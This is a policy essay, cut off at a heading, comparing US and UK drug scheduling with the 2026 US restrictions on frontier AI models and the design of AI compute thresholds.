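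"Collapsed" also seems too strong for recent years. When HHS recommended Schedule III for marijuana in 2023, some DEA officials resisted, according to press reports cited in Pozen's *Reading Tea Leaves on Marijuana* (2024). Attorney General Merrick Garland then signed the proposed rule, and Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to ask why the head of the DEA had not signed it. HHS prevailed at that stage because the DEA's superiors sided with HHS.

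The division of labour has become an issue in the hearing on marijuana as a whole. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report that questioned the roles of the DEA and the FDA in scheduling. Opponents of rescheduling asked the DEA's judge to reopen the hearing for testimony about the report. The judge refused but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). Angell reports that the DEA maintains the auditors' findings do not undermine its proposal.

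### The treaty route

Section 811(d)(1) exempts from most of this process any drug that the United States must control under a treaty that was in force on 27 October 1970. The Attorney General must put such a drug in whichever schedule he or she considers "most appropriate" for meeting the treaty's obligations, without the usual findings or procedures. The main such treaty is the United Nations' Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which covers cannabis, heroin and cocaine, among others.

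The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned in 1972 to have marijuana removed from the drug schedules or moved to Schedule V. In a memorandum that year, the Department of Justice concluded that the Attorney General could reject the petition without consulting health officials. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *NORML v. DEA* (1977).

The court pointed out that treaties cover the vast majority of drugs in the CSA. If any treaty obligation let the Attorney General bypass the health department, the exception would apply to almost every drug. The court therefore had the Attorney General first determine the least strict schedule that would satisfy the treaty, which is a legal question. Choosing a stricter schedule raises medical and scientific questions, so the health department must have its usual role in that choice.

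If Schedule III would satisfy the treaty for a drug, the Attorney General could refuse to move it to Schedule IV, whatever HHS advised, but could not insist on Schedule I without asking HHS.

The court thought the treaty required marijuana to be in Schedule I or II. The DEA's *Preliminary Note Regarding Treaty Considerations* later cited this part of the ruling as a reason not to move marijuana to a less restrictive schedule. In 2024 the Office of Legal Counsel decided that Schedule III would also satisfy the treaty if the DEA added some rules, though it called this another close question.

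That opinion allowed Todd Blanche, as acting Attorney General, to use the treaty route in April 2026 to loosen controls on medical marijuana. The ordinary route was slow. President Biden had asked for a review in October 2022, and the rule proposed in May 2024 was still awaiting a hearing. Jacob Sullum of Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that President Trump complained at a signing ceremony that officials were "slow-walking me on rescheduling". Blanche signed the order five days later, and it took effect the following week.

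In the order, the DEA criticised the 1977 court for relying on legislative history instead of the statute's plain text, but added that HHS's 2023 evaluation satisfied the ruling anyway. *U.S. joins much of the world in acknowledging medical marijuana*, a commentary by the law firm Harris Sliwoski, quotes Blanche as writing that the Attorney General was "not required to consider this HHS recommendation". Blanche still chose the option closest to HHS's findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

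This only partly answers the 1977 ruling. HHS had evaluated marijuana as a whole and recommended Schedule III for all of it, but the order moved only the medical supply. Sullum finds that distinction hard to reconcile with the CSA's criteria. Angell (2026) reports in *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move* that the D.C. Circuit refused in September to suspend the order while lawsuits continued. The court said only that the challengers had not met the "stringent requirements" for a suspension, so whether Blanche could use the treaty route this way remains open.

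### The dismissal of David Nutt

British scientists have less formal power over drug classes than HHS has over schedules. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 set up an expert body, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must consult it before they change a drug's class, but they do not have to follow its advice.

In 2004 the government followed the council's advice and moved cannabis from Class B to Class C, the least strict class. Ministers later became worried about stronger strains and mental illness, and asked the council to review the classification. In 2008 most of its members advised leaving cannabis in Class C, but the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it back to Class B from January 2009.

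David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who later led the study ranking 20 drugs by harm, chaired the council by then. He annoyed Smith early in 2009 with an article that compared the risks of ecstasy to those of horse riding. The council then recommended moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and the government refused. In October a research centre at King's College London published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the decision on cannabis. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days. Five other members of the council had resigned by mid-November.

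Johnson said Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. That is a reasonable rule for an adviser who campaigns. Ministers answer to voters for the drug laws, and Smith chose Class B partly for the message it would send, a matter on which pharmacologists have no special authority. But most of what Nutt published was about the relative harm of drugs, the subject he was there to advise on. Dismissing him for it gave later advisers a reason to keep quiet. In 2010 the government published principles in which it promised to respect its scientific advisers' academic freedom.

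### Restrictions on AI models in June 2026

No US statute sets out who should evaluate a dangerous AI model and who should decide what to do about it. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, called for only a voluntary framework, and ten days later the government used export controls instead.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

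The government seems to have acted because a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, could have given anyone Fable's hacking skills. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon. An official told the news site Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said it did at the government's request. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access.

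The government let Anthropic restore its models on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to The Information, a technology news site, they were still refusing to release information about it in early November.

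### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these steps function as a licensing regime. The government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Lawfare's analysis also calls the result a licensing system in practice. On this view, OpenAI agreed to the government's request because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

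The description fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. A licence is permission a company must get before it acts, and OpenAI did wait for something very like that. Fable was already on the market, so the order against Anthropic was closer to a product recall.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and a company hoping for quick clearance of its next model has a strong reason not to sue. An informal system could therefore last a long time without a judge deciding whether it was legal.

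Several critics object more to the lack of rules than to the power itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Transformer accepts that governments probably need the power to stop dangerous releases, but calls this version of it "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

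Anthropic's relations with the administration make officials' motive for restricting Fable harder to judge. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Without published standards, an outsider can't tell whether officials restricted Fable because it was dangerous or because they disliked Anthropic.

### The case for speed and secrecy

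If a jailbreak did unlock Fable's hacking skills, each day of public access could have helped attackers. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's security agencies had strengthened their defences, which might take a few weeks. A process like the one for marijuana, which has already taken more than four years, would be too slow to help.

There are also good reasons to keep some facts secret. People might have learned the jailbreak from a full public explanation of the June order, and publishing the NSA's benchmark might help attackers.

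These arguments justify temporarily hiding particular evidence, but not hiding the rules. Officials could conceal a jailbreak and still publish who decides, what standard they apply, how long a restriction lasts and how a company can appeal. Judges could review secret evidence in private, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does with requests for surveillance. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

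### The NSA, the DEA and the EU AI Office

Under the executive order, the NSA designates "covered frontier models". The European Commission designates models as having systemic risk, and its AI Office carries out most of that work.

| | DEA | NSA | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Enforcing drug law | Foreign intelligence and protecting sensitive government systems | Carrying out the AI Act |
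| Criteria | Public: three findings and eight factors | Classified benchmark | Public: a compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria |
| Outside expertise | HHS evaluation | Consultation with other officials | Independent scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a model |
| Record of decisions | Published rules with reasons | No publication required | Public list of systemic-risk models |
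| Ways to object | Hearing, then a federal appeals court | No appeal procedure in the order | Rebuttal, a request for reassessment after six months, and the EU courts |
| Formal effect | Controls backed by criminal law | Voluntary framework | Legal duties and fines |

The NSA knows far more about hacking than the DEA does about pharmacology, so it has less need for another department's scientific advice. But its two roles could conflict. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps the NSA both protect American networks and break into foreign ones. If the agency gets such a model a month before anyone else, it could report the flaws so companies can fix them, or keep some for its own use.

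Companies can predict the EU's decisions more easily than the NSA's, but the price of that openness is a cruder measure.

Just Security also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, and no limit on how long that access may last. Large companies with good connections in Washington might therefore gain the most. By contrast, the DEA must register most state-licensed doctors who apply.

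### Do security agencies over-classify?

An enforcement or security agency may be too strict because its failures to prevent harm are easier to see than the harm its caution causes. If it lets something dangerous through, everyone can see the disaster and blame the agency. Few people trace the harm back to the agency's decision when excessive caution leaves a patient without treatment or keeps a hospital from finding a flaw.

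Marks observes that the DEA puts drugs in highly restrictive schedules more often than it loosens or removes controls. This is weak evidence of bias, because new drugs start outside the schedules. Even a neutral agency would add more drugs than it removed if chemists kept inventing dangerous ones.

Cases where two sets of officials looked at the same drug are a better test. In 1986 the DEA's own administrative judge recommended Schedule III for MDMA, but the agency's head chose Schedule I. In 1988 the same judge recommended Schedule II for marijuana, but the DEA kept it in Schedule I. The DEA also wanted stricter control than HHS did for kratom in 2018 and, by most accounts, for marijuana in 2023.

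The stricter position isn't always a mistake, though. In 2004 the DEA asked HHS to consider moving painkillers that combine hydrocodone with another medicine from Schedule III to Schedule II. HHS recommended against the move in 2008 and reversed its position only in 2013, after years of rising opioid deaths. The DEA looks right in hindsight, but in the same period it let the production quota for oxycodone more than quadruple. HHS has also been strict at times, and supported keeping marijuana in Schedule I as late as 2016.

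The DEA's record therefore suggests that it has been strict with drugs that had no established place in medicine, and much less strict with drugs that doctors and a large industry already relied on. If the NSA behaved the same way, it might be strict with models from unfamiliar companies and lenient with those from companies that already supplied the government.

The events of June provide little evidence for or against the NSA, because the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. The restrictions lasted only 19 days for Anthropic's models and about 12 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range, but that doesn't prove the delay was a mistake, because many real networks are easier to break into.

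Secrecy makes the claim about the NSA almost impossible to test. The DEA publishes its decisions with reasons, so researchers can criticise each one. If the NSA's designations stay secret, outsiders won't be able to count how often it classifies too strictly or too leniently.

### What experts cannot settle

A natural response to these problems is to let independent scientists decide. Lawrence and Pozen would take a step in that direction by removing scheduling authority from the DEA. But they also want more people to take part in scheduling decisions, because these involve disputes about values that scientific training does not resolve. In *Two Paths to Drug Reform*, Pozen (2026) objects that the current framework "indefensibly ignores all but a small set of medical considerations". In their reply, *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, Gillespie and Oliva (2026)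 welcome Lawrence and Pozen's attempt to explain why drug policy institutions keep failing.

Two pharmacologists can agree about the effects of cannabis and still disagree about whether adults should be allowed to use it for pleasure. AI raises similar disputes. The June order treated a French hospital's security team and a foreign spy alike because both were foreign nationals. An evaluator can estimate how much each would gain from the model, but cannot determine how much weight an American official should give to the welfare of patients in France.

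Nutt's dismissal and the five days between Trump's complaint and Blanche's order both suggest that political control has its own problems. It would probably be better to separate the measurement from the decision. AISI already does the measurement in Britain. It publishes what a model did in its tests, along with any errors AISI made in setting them up, and leaves any restriction to others. Elected officials, or people who answer to them, could then decide what to do and give their reasons in public.

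A law that divided the work this way would have to be clearer than the CSA about what "binding" means. It should specify which findings the deciding officials must accept and for how long. New evidence about an AI model could arrive within days, so the law should also specify who examines evidence that arrives before the officials decide.

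## How a classification is changed

Evidence about a drug or a model continues to accumulate after officials classify it. The CSA lets the DEA add a drug to the schedules, move it between them or remove it, and any interested party may petition for a change. The DEA can put a new drug in Schedule I about a month after announcing its intention, but campaigners have been trying to loosen marijuana's classification since 1972.

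### Temporary scheduling

The fast route is temporary scheduling, which Congress created in 1984 in what is now section 811(h). The Attorney General may use it when doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Congressional Research Service contrasts this test with the fuller fact-finding of ordinary scheduling. Officials consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. They must publish a notice 30 days ahead and consider any comments from HHS, but they do not need an HHS evaluation or a hearing.

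A temporary order lasts two years, and the Attorney General can extend it for a third year while permanent scheduling is in progress. Nobody can appeal the order directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that defendants charged under it can challenge it.

The emergency procedure in the Controlled Substances Act can only place a drug in Schedule I. The Act has no equivalent procedure for loosening controls, even if a new trial shows that a Schedule I drug saves lives.

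The time limit is meant to make officials follow up with a proper evaluation, but it doesn't always work. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put all chemicals closely related to fentanyl in Schedule I. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026), a blog post about a report by federal auditors, the DEA did not ask HHS to start evaluating the chemicals until April 2019, and HHS sent its first evaluations in July 2020, after the original two years had ended. FDA officials told the auditors that the class might contain close to 24 million chemicals, far too many to evaluate one by one. Congress kept extending the order until it made the controls permanent in July 2025.

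Temporary scheduling can also fail. On 31 August 2016 the DEA announced that it would add the two main active chemicals in kratom, a plant some people take for pain, to Schedule I. More than 140,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and dozens of members of Congress asked the DEA to wait. In October the DEA withdrew its notice, invited public comments and asked the FDA for an evaluation. HHS eventually advised against control.

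Section 811(h) did not oblige the DEA to listen to kratom's users. They succeeded because many of them complained to Congress. Someone who makes or takes an obscure new chemical has no such allies. Kratom's popularity helped to keep it out of the schedules, although the DEA had treated marijuana's popularity as evidence of its potential for abuse.

### Hydrocodone

Moving a drug to a stricter schedule by the ordinary route can also take a long time, particularly if many patients use it. Hydrocodone combinations such as Vicodin, which mix an opioid with a milder painkiller, were among the most widely prescribed medicines in the United States. In 2004 the DEA asked HHS about moving them from Schedule III to Schedule II, and HHS agreed only in December 2013. The DEA published its final rule about eight months later, and the new controls started on 6 October 2014.

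Patients could no longer get refills, and doctors could generally no longer phone in a prescription. Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) compared the twelve months after the change with the twelve before. Pharmacies dispensed 26.3 million (22%) fewer prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations and 1.1 billion (16%) fewer tablets. Lost refills accounted for nearly three-quarters of the drop in prescriptions.

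Some demand seems to have shifted to other opioid painkillers, for which prescriptions rose by about 5%. The number of tablets also fell less than the number of prescriptions, which suggests that doctors wrote larger prescriptions to make up for the lost refills. Habbouche and colleagues (2018) found that the first prescription after surgery grew by the equivalent of about seven tablets among patients in Michigan.

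The national comparison had no control group, and opioid prescribing had been falling since about 2012, so the new schedule probably did not cause the whole drop. But a 22% fall in one year is large, and the lost refills are what one would expect from a rule that abolished them.

### Marijuana since 1972

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970 as a provisional measure. The table gives the main steps since then.

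| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1972 | NORML petitions to remove marijuana from the schedules or move it to Schedule V |
| 1988 | A DEA judge recommends Schedule II |
| 1989 | The DEA refuses |
| 1991 | An appeals court sends the case back to the DEA |
| 1992 | The DEA refuses again |
| 1994 | The appeals court upholds the refusal |
| 2001, 2011, 2016 | The DEA denies later petitions |
| August 2023 | HHS recommends Schedule III |
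| May 2024 | The Justice Department proposes Schedule III |
| January 2025 | A DEA judge suspends the hearing before any testimony |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders officials to speed up the move |
| April 2026 | Medical marijuana moves to Schedule III, and officials announce a new hearing on all marijuana |
| June and July 2026 | The new hearing takes place |
| November 2026 | The parties file their final briefs |

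NORML's petition to reschedule marijuana failed after 22 years. According to Kreit in *Federal Marijuana Reform and the Controlled Substances Act*, the organisation had lowered its request to Schedule II by the time a judge, Francis Young, heard it in 1988. Young borrowed a standard from malpractice law, under which a treatment is accepted if "a respectable minority of physicians" accept it. Another group petitioned in 2002 and was refused nine years later.

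The change has been slow even with HHS in favour. The DEA judge suspended the first hearing after some participants accused the DEA of secretly siding with opponents of the proposal it was supposed to defend. According to Gibson Dunn, the judge was the agency's only one, and he retired in July 2025 with the hearing still suspended. Officials formally withdrew that hearing in April 2026 and arranged the new one.

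NORML reports that the DEA admitted only opponents of rescheduling to the 2026 hearing, so the agency had to argue for the change. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026), the official page for the case, has transcripts for 11 days of hearings. The judge, Derek Julius, paused the case on 29 September to consider the Government Accountability Office's report on drug scheduling. He later added the report to a record that already held over 2,500 pages of testimony.

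Julius had not yet decided the case as of 6 November, according to Angell. The decision will be only a recommendation, which the DEA can reject, as it did with Young's in 1989. Lawsuits are likely whatever the outcome.

### Whether the schedules are a one-way ratchet

Hydrocodone and marijuana look like good evidence that drug controls are easier to tighten than to loosen. After HHS recommended each change, the DEA took eight months to tighten the controls on hydrocodone, but it has spent more than three years on loosening them for marijuana as a whole. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because marijuana is more controversial and a new administration took office halfway through that process. The eight months also don't include the years HHS spent resisting the hydrocodone change before it agreed.

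Other drugs have moved down quickly. In January 2015 the DEA removed naloxegol, a treatment for constipation caused by opioids, from the schedules, four months after the FDA approved it. Naloxegol had been in Schedule II only because chemists derive it from a compound found in opium. Epidiolex, the cannabidiol medicine, left Schedule I about three months after its approval. The DEA also moved Marinol, the THC capsule, down to Schedule III after finding little evidence that people abused it.

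All three were finished, FDA-approved products that a company wanted to sell. In 2015 Congress also set the DEA a 90-day deadline for scheduling most newly approved medicines that need control. The ratchet therefore seems to hold mainly for substances that nobody has taken through FDA approval, such as the marijuana plant.

The burden of proof is one reason a drug's classification is hard to change. Kreit points out that the CSA lets the DEA put a drug in Schedule I whether there are thousands of studies of its medical value or none. Moving it out under the DEA's old test required well-controlled trials, which Schedule I makes harder to run. Each rule might be defensible alone, but together they make an early mistake hard to correct.

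Strict definitions probably mattered even more for marijuana, since HHS reversed its position mainly by replacing the test for accepted medical use. But the looser test may not last. According to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), the FDA told the auditors that its two-part test was never meant to be the standard.

Kreit also blames the DEA's focus on criminal enforcement, which might make it reluctant to give up control of a drug. The auditors' report offers some evidence against this. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, notes that the DEA's position matched HHS's in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. But an agency can also delay when it dislikes a recommendation, and a count of final decisions leaves out pending cases.

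Agencies can easily delay a decision when the law sets no deadline. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office examined petitions from religious groups seeking exemptions from drug controls. One had been pending for almost five years and another for almost eight, and the DEA's guidance gave no time frame for deciding.

These obstacles can be overcome, as the April order on medical marijuana shows. Congress can loosen or tighten controls on a drug without making any findings, and it has done both with hemp, which it legalised in 2018 and defined more narrowly in November 2025. But the CSA has no routine way to loosen controls on a drug that no company or politician supports.

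### How AI thresholds change

Lawmakers have revised or abandoned several AI triggers, mostly with much less effort than it takes to reschedule a drug. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without having to hold a hearing or show that large models were safe.

No model on the market had crossed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations when President Biden issued the order in 2023, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation. The first to do so, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out a month after the order ended. The same threshold appears in the three state laws and in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Maldonado argues that it never had a strong technical basis.

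The EU has the most flexible formal procedure. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

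The threshold can move in either direction under this procedure. The EU's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, is a little more like the drug schedules. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. The second condition could be hard to meet, since removing almost any rule takes away some protection.

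Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold itself from 2027. Legislators who keep this power can't blame an agency for a bad threshold, but they also have to find time to pass a bill whenever changes in the technology require an update.

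New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, before it took effect. Maldonado explains that the original version covered models that had cost at least $100 million in compute, as well as distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of stronger ones. The amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. This widened the law by removing the cost floor but narrowed it by dropping distilled models.

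Companies can change their own thresholds fastest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, to its own framework. Each company may have had good reasons, but a company can also find reasons to move a threshold when its next model is close to reaching it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change.

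AI triggers may prove easier to loosen than to tighten, unlike drug schedules. The people who would gain from a looser drug schedule are mostly patients, researchers and users, few of whom have much influence in Washington. AI developers have money, lobbyists and a strong interest in higher thresholds. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 fivefold before passing it, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The record is mixed, however, because the EU has also added a prohibition, and Illinois went further than California by requiring audits.

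### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Revision matters more for AI than for drugs. Heroin is the same molecule it was in 1970. Officials reconsider a drug because they have learned more about it or people have started to use it differently. But a compute threshold can go out of date even if nobody learns anything new about the models it covers, because developers keep training new ones.

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. No model had reached that threshold in 2023, but by 2030 it would cover many models well behind the leaders. Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

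Jared Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that these projections may be too high. A count of models also exaggerates the burden, because the state laws impose their strictest duties only on large companies, and a few of those companies could account for a large share of the 200 models.

More importantly, a model can be ordinary compared with its rivals and still be dangerous. If training becomes about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same compute becomes about 216 times as effective after three years. A model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2026 would then be about as capable as one that needed 2 × 10^28 in late 2023. It would be far more capable than anything Biden's officials had seen when they chose the 10^26 threshold, even if a hundred other models were just as good.

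Whether a fixed threshold eventually covers too many models therefore depends on why lawmakers set it. If they wanted to watch the few developers closest to unknown dangers, 200 models are too many. If they wanted to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon, no number is too many as long as all of them could do that. But because efficiency also improves below the threshold, more of these dangerous models will fall below it each year, even as the total number above it grows.

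### Relative lines and expiry dates

An alternative to a fixed threshold is a relative one, which covers only models close to the most advanced. The EU Act defines "high-impact capabilities" this way, although it also sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a model is presumed to have them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

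A relative line keeps the number of covered models manageable, but one company's decision can change the duties of all the others. Suppose the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, so that the factor-of-ten rule covers any model trained with more than 5 × 10^25. If a rival then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the line rises to 5 × 10^26, and the rule no longer covers models trained with 10^26, although they are as capable as before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

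The CSA also ranks drugs relative to one another, but that causes less trouble because the comparison drugs hardly change. If chemists invented a much stronger opioid every few months, and officials compared each older drug only with the newest, oxycodone would soon look mild.

A better argument for letting older models drop out of a restricted class is that once many companies offer the same capability, restricting one of them protects few people, and defenders have had time to use the capability too. This is fairly persuasive for finding software flaws, which people can repair, but much less so for designing pathogens, because the public can't be immunized in a few weeks.

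Maldonado proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would avoid tying the law to compute or to a company's rank. But the definition would depend on tests that soon become too easy for the strongest models, and the agency would have broad discretion. Developers would also have less warning, since a company could start training a model under one definition and finish under another.

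Lawmakers could instead give a threshold an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone renews it. Temporary drug scheduling works like this, and it puts the burden on whoever wants the control to continue. This can go wrong, as it did with the fentanyl order, which Congress kept renewing for years while the evaluation lagged. A threshold could also lapse at a dangerous moment because legislators were deadlocked over something else.

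The right expiry period would also be hard to choose. Two years is short for a drug evaluation, but with a sixfold efficiency gain each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a thirty-sixth in that time. An annual expiry would fit the technology better, but it would let opponents end the rule in any year by blocking the vote to renew it.

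## How classifications are evaded

Even when officials keep a threshold up to date, makers can learn to keep products that worry officials just outside it. AI thresholds are too new to provide much evidence of this, so most of it comes from drugs.

### Replacing a banned drug

Anyone can look up whether a drug is on a list of named substances, and a laboratory can usually tell whether a sample matches a listed drug. But a chemist who slightly alters a listed drug has made a substance that isn't on the list.

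Officials call these unlisted drugs new psychoactive substances. Countries had reported 1,525 of them to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime by August 2026, according to UNODC (2026), including 110 that first appeared in 2025/6. On average, one stays on a national market for less than two years, about as long as a temporary scheduling order lasts in the United States. By the time officials finish a full evaluation, sellers may have switched to another drug.

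The EU's drugs agency recorded 50 new substances in 2025, about one a week, and now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026), which counts only substances on the global market in a single year, found 755 in 2024.

EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) attributes part of the change to evasion. It describes a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch ingredients and sell newer drugs to get around controls. The totals don't prove that bans cause new drugs, since chemists also look for cheaper or stronger products and laboratories are getting better at detecting new drugs.

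Opioids are probably the clearest case. After China controlled the whole fentanyl family in 2019, new fentanyl variants largely stopped appearing in Europe. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* reports that all seven new synthetic opioids notified to its warning system in 2024 were nitazenes, a different family of opioids. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl, so the replacement can be worse than the original.

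The closest AI equivalent of a drug list is a restriction on named models, such as the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If that order had been permanent, it would have had to define which later versions it covered, or Anthropic's next release would have fallen outside it.

### The hemp limit

In 2018, Congress separated hemp from marijuana by defining hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the plant's main intoxicating compound, by dry weight. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) describes a resulting "farm bill loophole" in which, on some readings of the law, a product could meet the limit and still contain plenty of other intoxicating compounds.

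Some sellers made heavy products. A 4-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC and stay at the 0.3% limit, and Colorado counts 10 milligrams as a full serving of a marijuana edible. Other sellers used delta-8 THC, a related compound that the limit did not cover.

A third group sold flower rich in THCA, which isn't intoxicating until heat turns it into THC. Terpenes and Testing's *The 2026 Hemp Redefinition* (2026), from the cannabis trade press, gives the example of flower with 0.1% delta-9 THC and 20% THCA. A gram of THCA can become at most 0.877 grams of THC, so the flower's potential THC is 0.1 + (0.877 × 20), or about 17.6%. For anyone who smokes it, this is ordinary marijuana. The sellers' legal argument was always shaky, though, because federal pre-harvest tests of hemp already counted THCA.

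Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025. The 0.3% limit will apply to total THC, including THCA, and a finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. The definition also excludes compounds that manufacturers make outside the plant.

All of this was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, but only a small part did. A funding law signed on 2 September postponed the rest to 11 December, according to the lawyer Rod Kight in Cannabis Law Report's *Most of the federal hemp ban delayed until December 11* (2026). Since 12 November, federal law has excluded products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce, according to *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect* (Angell, 2026). Delta-8 occurs naturally in the plant, so it stayed legal for another month.

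Even the December date may change. *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations* (Angell, 2026) reported on 4 December that two senators had rewritten a bill that would replace the ban with regulation.

The new limit should close the loophole, but it also covers far more than the loophole. A 10-milligram THC drink contains 25 times the permitted amount (Reed, 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). A 30-gram bottle of cannabidiol oil with 0.1% THC would contain 75 times the limit, although someone who took a gram a day would get only 1 milligram of THC. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, told Reed that the rules would eliminate 95% of products in its market. The group has an obvious interest in a large figure, but it is right that the rules would eliminate many products.

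Some sellers also can't tell whether the definition covers their products. Congress gave the FDA until February 2026 to list the compounds with effects similar to THC. The agency had published nothing by early September, according to Terpenes and Testing.

### Why a proxy fails once companies respond

Lawmakers cared about whether a product would get people high, and the 2018 limit used delta-9 THC as an easily measured proxy for that. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* examines rules whose proxies stop serving their purpose. Such a rule may be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it should not. The old hemp definition was underinclusive, and the new one looks overinclusive.

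A proxy works at first because it usually accompanies the real concern, and nobody has a reason to separate the two until a legal limit gives people one. Hemp sellers had customers who wanted to get high, so they kept their products intoxicating and lowered only the measurement that the law limited. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less useful once people have an incentive to change it.

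Nvidia has twice designed AI chips to fit within US export limits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China if they exceeded both a set processing speed and a set speed for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its A100 and H100 chips, kept most of the processing power, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. A new rule covered those chips a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 officials required a licence for that too.

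Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around an export-control threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The first correction took a year, during which Chinese companies bought many chips.

Proxies can also fail when no one is gaming them. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could do more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept improving, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised the limit to 85,000 million, about 436 times as high. LawAI notes that by the late 1990s people could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using the same measure until 2006.

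Regular updates can deal with a proxy that goes out of date, at least for a while. They are less effective against companies that redesign their products to avoid a rule, because these companies can design around each new limit. Some redesigns do achieve the rule's purpose, as when a developer stays below a capability threshold by removing a dangerous skill from its model.

### Models just below a compute line

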